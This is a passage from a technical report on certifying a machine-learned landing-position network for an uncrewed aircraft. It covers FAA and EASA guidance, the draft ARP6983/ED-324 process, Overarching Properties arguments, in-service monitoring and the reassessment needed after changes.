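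The FAA also wants evidence about the finished network, not only about the process that produced it. In meetings with industry, it has listed six characteristics for applicants to address: precision, behaviour, expected error, confidence level, sensitivity to small input changes, and completeness of the data. Evidence of this kind suits a fault tree, which requires an error rate and can't use a certificate of good process. But the FAA's definition of "unintended behaviour" covers only the network's outputs when its inputs are outside the ODD. If the landing network mistakes a roof for a pad in permitted weather, that counts as expected error, so an applicant who looked for unintended behaviour only outside the ODD would miss it.

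### ARP6983/ED-324 and the W-shaped process

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing ARP6983/ED-324, a standard that both authorities could recognise. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and its web page for the committee, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

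The first edition will cover only DAL C and D, because the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for A and B. It deals with supervised learning that ends before the network enters service. A separate analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is planned for mid-2027.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft leaves the system-level safety assessment largely unchanged but adds considerations specific to machine learning. They caution that the text may still change. Engineers would still start from failure conditions and assign safety requirements to the learned component, but developers would use new methods to show that the component meets them.

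Aircraft development is usually drawn as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. The draft uses two connected Vs, which form a W. For the landing network, the work would go roughly like this:

1. System engineers give the component its requirements and error limits, and the developers describe its ODD.
2. The developers collect and check the data, then divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
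3. They train the network.
4. They test it on the development computers against its requirements.
5. They write an exact description of the frozen network, with every operation and the connections between them.
6. Programmers implement that description on the aircraft's computer, following the usual software and hardware standards.
7. Testers confirm that the installed network still meets its requirements, then test it as part of the landing guidance.

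The first V ends with the tests in step 4, and the description in step 5 connects it to the second V. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) explain why this connection needs attention in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*. Computers round numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the result. An aircraft computer may also use less precise numbers than the computer on which the developers trained the network.

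Their method gives part of the error allowance to this difference. If *f* is the true position, *f*₁ the trained network's answer and *f*₂ the installed network's answer, then on a given set of test images

max |*f* − *f*₂| ≤ max |*f* − *f*₁| + max |*f*₁ − *f*₂|

Suppose the limit is one metre and the trained network's largest error on the test images is 0.85 metres. The installed network then meets the limit on those images if its answers stay within 0.15 metres of the trained network's. This calculation does not cover images outside the test set. In their industrial examples, Valot and colleagues found that installed networks could keep the required properties even with less precise numbers.

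### What is binding and what is draft

| Document | Status | Relevance to the example aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness rules, including SC-VTOL in Europe | Binding on applicants | Set the safety targets, whether or not a component is learned |
| EU AI Act | Law in force since August 2024, with duties phased in | Reaches aviation through changes to EU aviation law |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | Covers only Levels 1 and 2 |
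| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Explores Level 3 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications | Prepares for assistance and teaming |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy | Favours fixed networks and low-risk uses |
| FAA issue paper for Collins | Agreed means of compliance | Applies to an advisory function at DAL D |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft standard | Covers only DAL C and D |

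The landing network's training method fits this guidance, but its role doesn't, because the aircraft flies without a pilot and a wrong position can be catastrophic. A manufacturer would have to negotiate its own conditions with the authority, and following every document in the table would not guarantee approval.

### The Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are considering a more general basis for approving unusual software, called the Overarching Properties. Instead of following a fixed list of activities, the applicant argues that the product has three properties:

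- Intent means that the written description of the product's behaviour is correct and complete compared with what people want from it.
- Correctness means that the product does what the description requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity means that any part of the product that the description doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

In their FAA-funded report, Paul and colleagues turn these properties into arguments for a neural network with an input filter. An applicant must support the premises of each argument with evidence. The conventional hardware and software around the network can still follow existing standards.

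To establish intent, the applicant must show that the network's requirements are correct, complete and verifiable. The argument must also cover the training data, because the network learns from them much of what a programmer would find in detailed requirements. The data must suit the operating conditions and contain no wrong or malicious examples. If the landing requirement omits late positions, or the wrong pad is marked in the training images, the argument for intent fails even if the network learns its examples perfectly.

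To establish correctness, the applicant must show that the training process was sound and that the network meets its requirements on the separate qualification data. Testers check the trained network against these data, then check the version on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. Camera images must go through the same processing in training, testing and flight. The report leaves engineers to verify that processing separately, so an assessor has to confirm that they have done so.

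Innocuity is harder to argue, because reviewers can't pick out the parts of a network that serve no requirement. Paul and colleagues therefore replace the search for unnecessary parts with an argument about failure conditions:

1. The safety assessment has identified every failure condition of the learned component.
2. A requirement on the component, or on the equipment that uses its output, mitigates each one.
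3. Therefore, no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and the mitigations work. But Paul and colleagues concede that the first premise is hard to prove, and one missing failure condition would invalidate the argument.

Engineers can partly repair the argument by defining the network's failure conditions by class of output rather than by cause. This makes the first premise much easier to support but the second harder, because the mitigation for "wrong position" has to work for every cause, including those nobody has found. Neither training on known image variations nor comparing three similar networks can do this.

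Engineers also need to quantify how well a defence mitigates errors. A monitor that misses one error in ten and a monitor that misses one in a million both mitigate errors, but only the second may be good enough for the landing. The report lists how to quantify a network's failure probability as an open question. The innocuity argument therefore helps engineers check that every output class has a defence, but they still need the fault tree to show that the defence is strong enough.

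Paul and colleagues did not supply the evidence for each premise. The FAA published the report as research, with a notice that it is not FAA policy. A manufacturer could use it to structure a discussion with the authority but could not cite it as an accepted way to comply.

### Monitoring the network in service

A frozen network can become less safe as its operating conditions change. A new glass tower may reflect light onto a pad, an operator may change the lights, or the lens may get scratched. Some of these changes make difficult images more frequent, and others produce images unlike any in the training data. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect such drift, falling performance and unexpected behaviour after the system enters service.

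Engineers can answer this from recorded flight data only if they decide before the first flight what to record. Bezzecchi and colleagues list monitoring safe use, continuing the safety assessment and investigating accidents as three uses for the records. For each landing, the example aircraft could store the positions given by the network and the second sensor, any alarms, the weather and the software versions. A separate camera at the pad could measure where the aircraft touched down and so reveal errors, including those shared by the network and the sensor.

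Counting errors becomes less useful as the permitted error rate falls. A fleet of 100 aircraft makes about 60,000 landings a month. If the network may be wrong once in 10,000 landings, engineers expect six errors a month. Fourteen or more would occur by chance in only about 0.4% of months, so that number would justify an investigation. If the limit is one in ten million landings and the true rate rises to ten times that, the fleet will produce only one error every 500 days on average.

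Engineers therefore need to record near-failures too, such as a position that was wrong for a quarter of a second or a disagreement just below the monitor's threshold. If the typical disagreement between the network and the second sensor grows from 8 to 12 centimetres across the fleet, engineers will detect the change within a day from 2,000 landings, long before anyone sees a harmful error. They should also keep images from a random sample of ordinary landings, because otherwise they will study only the problems the monitor already recognises.

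### What has to be redone after a change

NASA (2023), in slides on machine learning in aviation, listed full recertification and continuous authorisation among the possible ways to manage changes. Which evidence remains valid depends on the change. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects an impact analysis for any change to the computer or software that runs the network, and that the earlier approval doesn't automatically carry over. For the example aircraft, the analysis might lead to the following work:

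| Change | What engineers have to redo | What can usually stay |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Data review, tests for every row of the hazard table, fresh random landings, installed-network tests, and the check's miss rate | Severity classes and hardware failure rates |
| New camera or lens | Camera FMEA, input filter settings, simulator's camera model, network tests with new images, and common-cause analysis | Severity classes and data on how often each kind of weather occurs |
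| New processor | Processor FMEA, timing tests, and comparison of the trained and installed networks | Training data |
| New city or repainted pad | ODD, condition frequencies, network and monitor tests, and emergency landing sites | Most hardware failure rates |
| New monitor threshold | False-alarm and miss rates, and both landing entries in the SSA | The network's own error rate |

The check's miss rate is easy to overlook after retraining because the check itself hasn't changed. Suppose the old network was wrong once in ten million landings and the check missed one error in a thousand, which just met the budget of 10⁻¹⁰. Retraining halves the network's error rate, but 1% of the remaining errors now occur in glare that also blinds the check. The rate of undetected errors becomes

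5 × 10⁻⁸ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Although undetected errors are now 5.5 times as frequent as before, the network itself has improved, so engineers testing only the network would have judged the change a success.

### Why learning in flight fits poorly

A network that keeps learning in service would need this reassessment after each change, which on the example aircraft might mean after every landing. Simulating 30 million landings takes 1,000 computers about ten days, so the network would have changed many times before engineers finished testing one version. Networks on aircraft flying different routes would also learn different things, so a good record on one aircraft would be weaker evidence about the others.

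Training the network in service on the second sensor's output would remove the independence that the AND gate assumes. That sensor is the obvious source of labels for new images, since there is no surveyor on board to supply the correct positions. But if it places a pad two metres too far to the left, the network will learn the same error. The two positions would then agree more often, so the monitor would raise fewer alarms even though the aircraft had become more dangerous.

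Designers could put a fixed monitor around the changing network and claim nothing about the network's accuracy. The monitor would have to meet the whole budget alone, so it could miss no more than one wrong position in ten billion. It is more practical to collect images in flight, retrain the network on the ground a few times a year, and install each version only after the reassessment.
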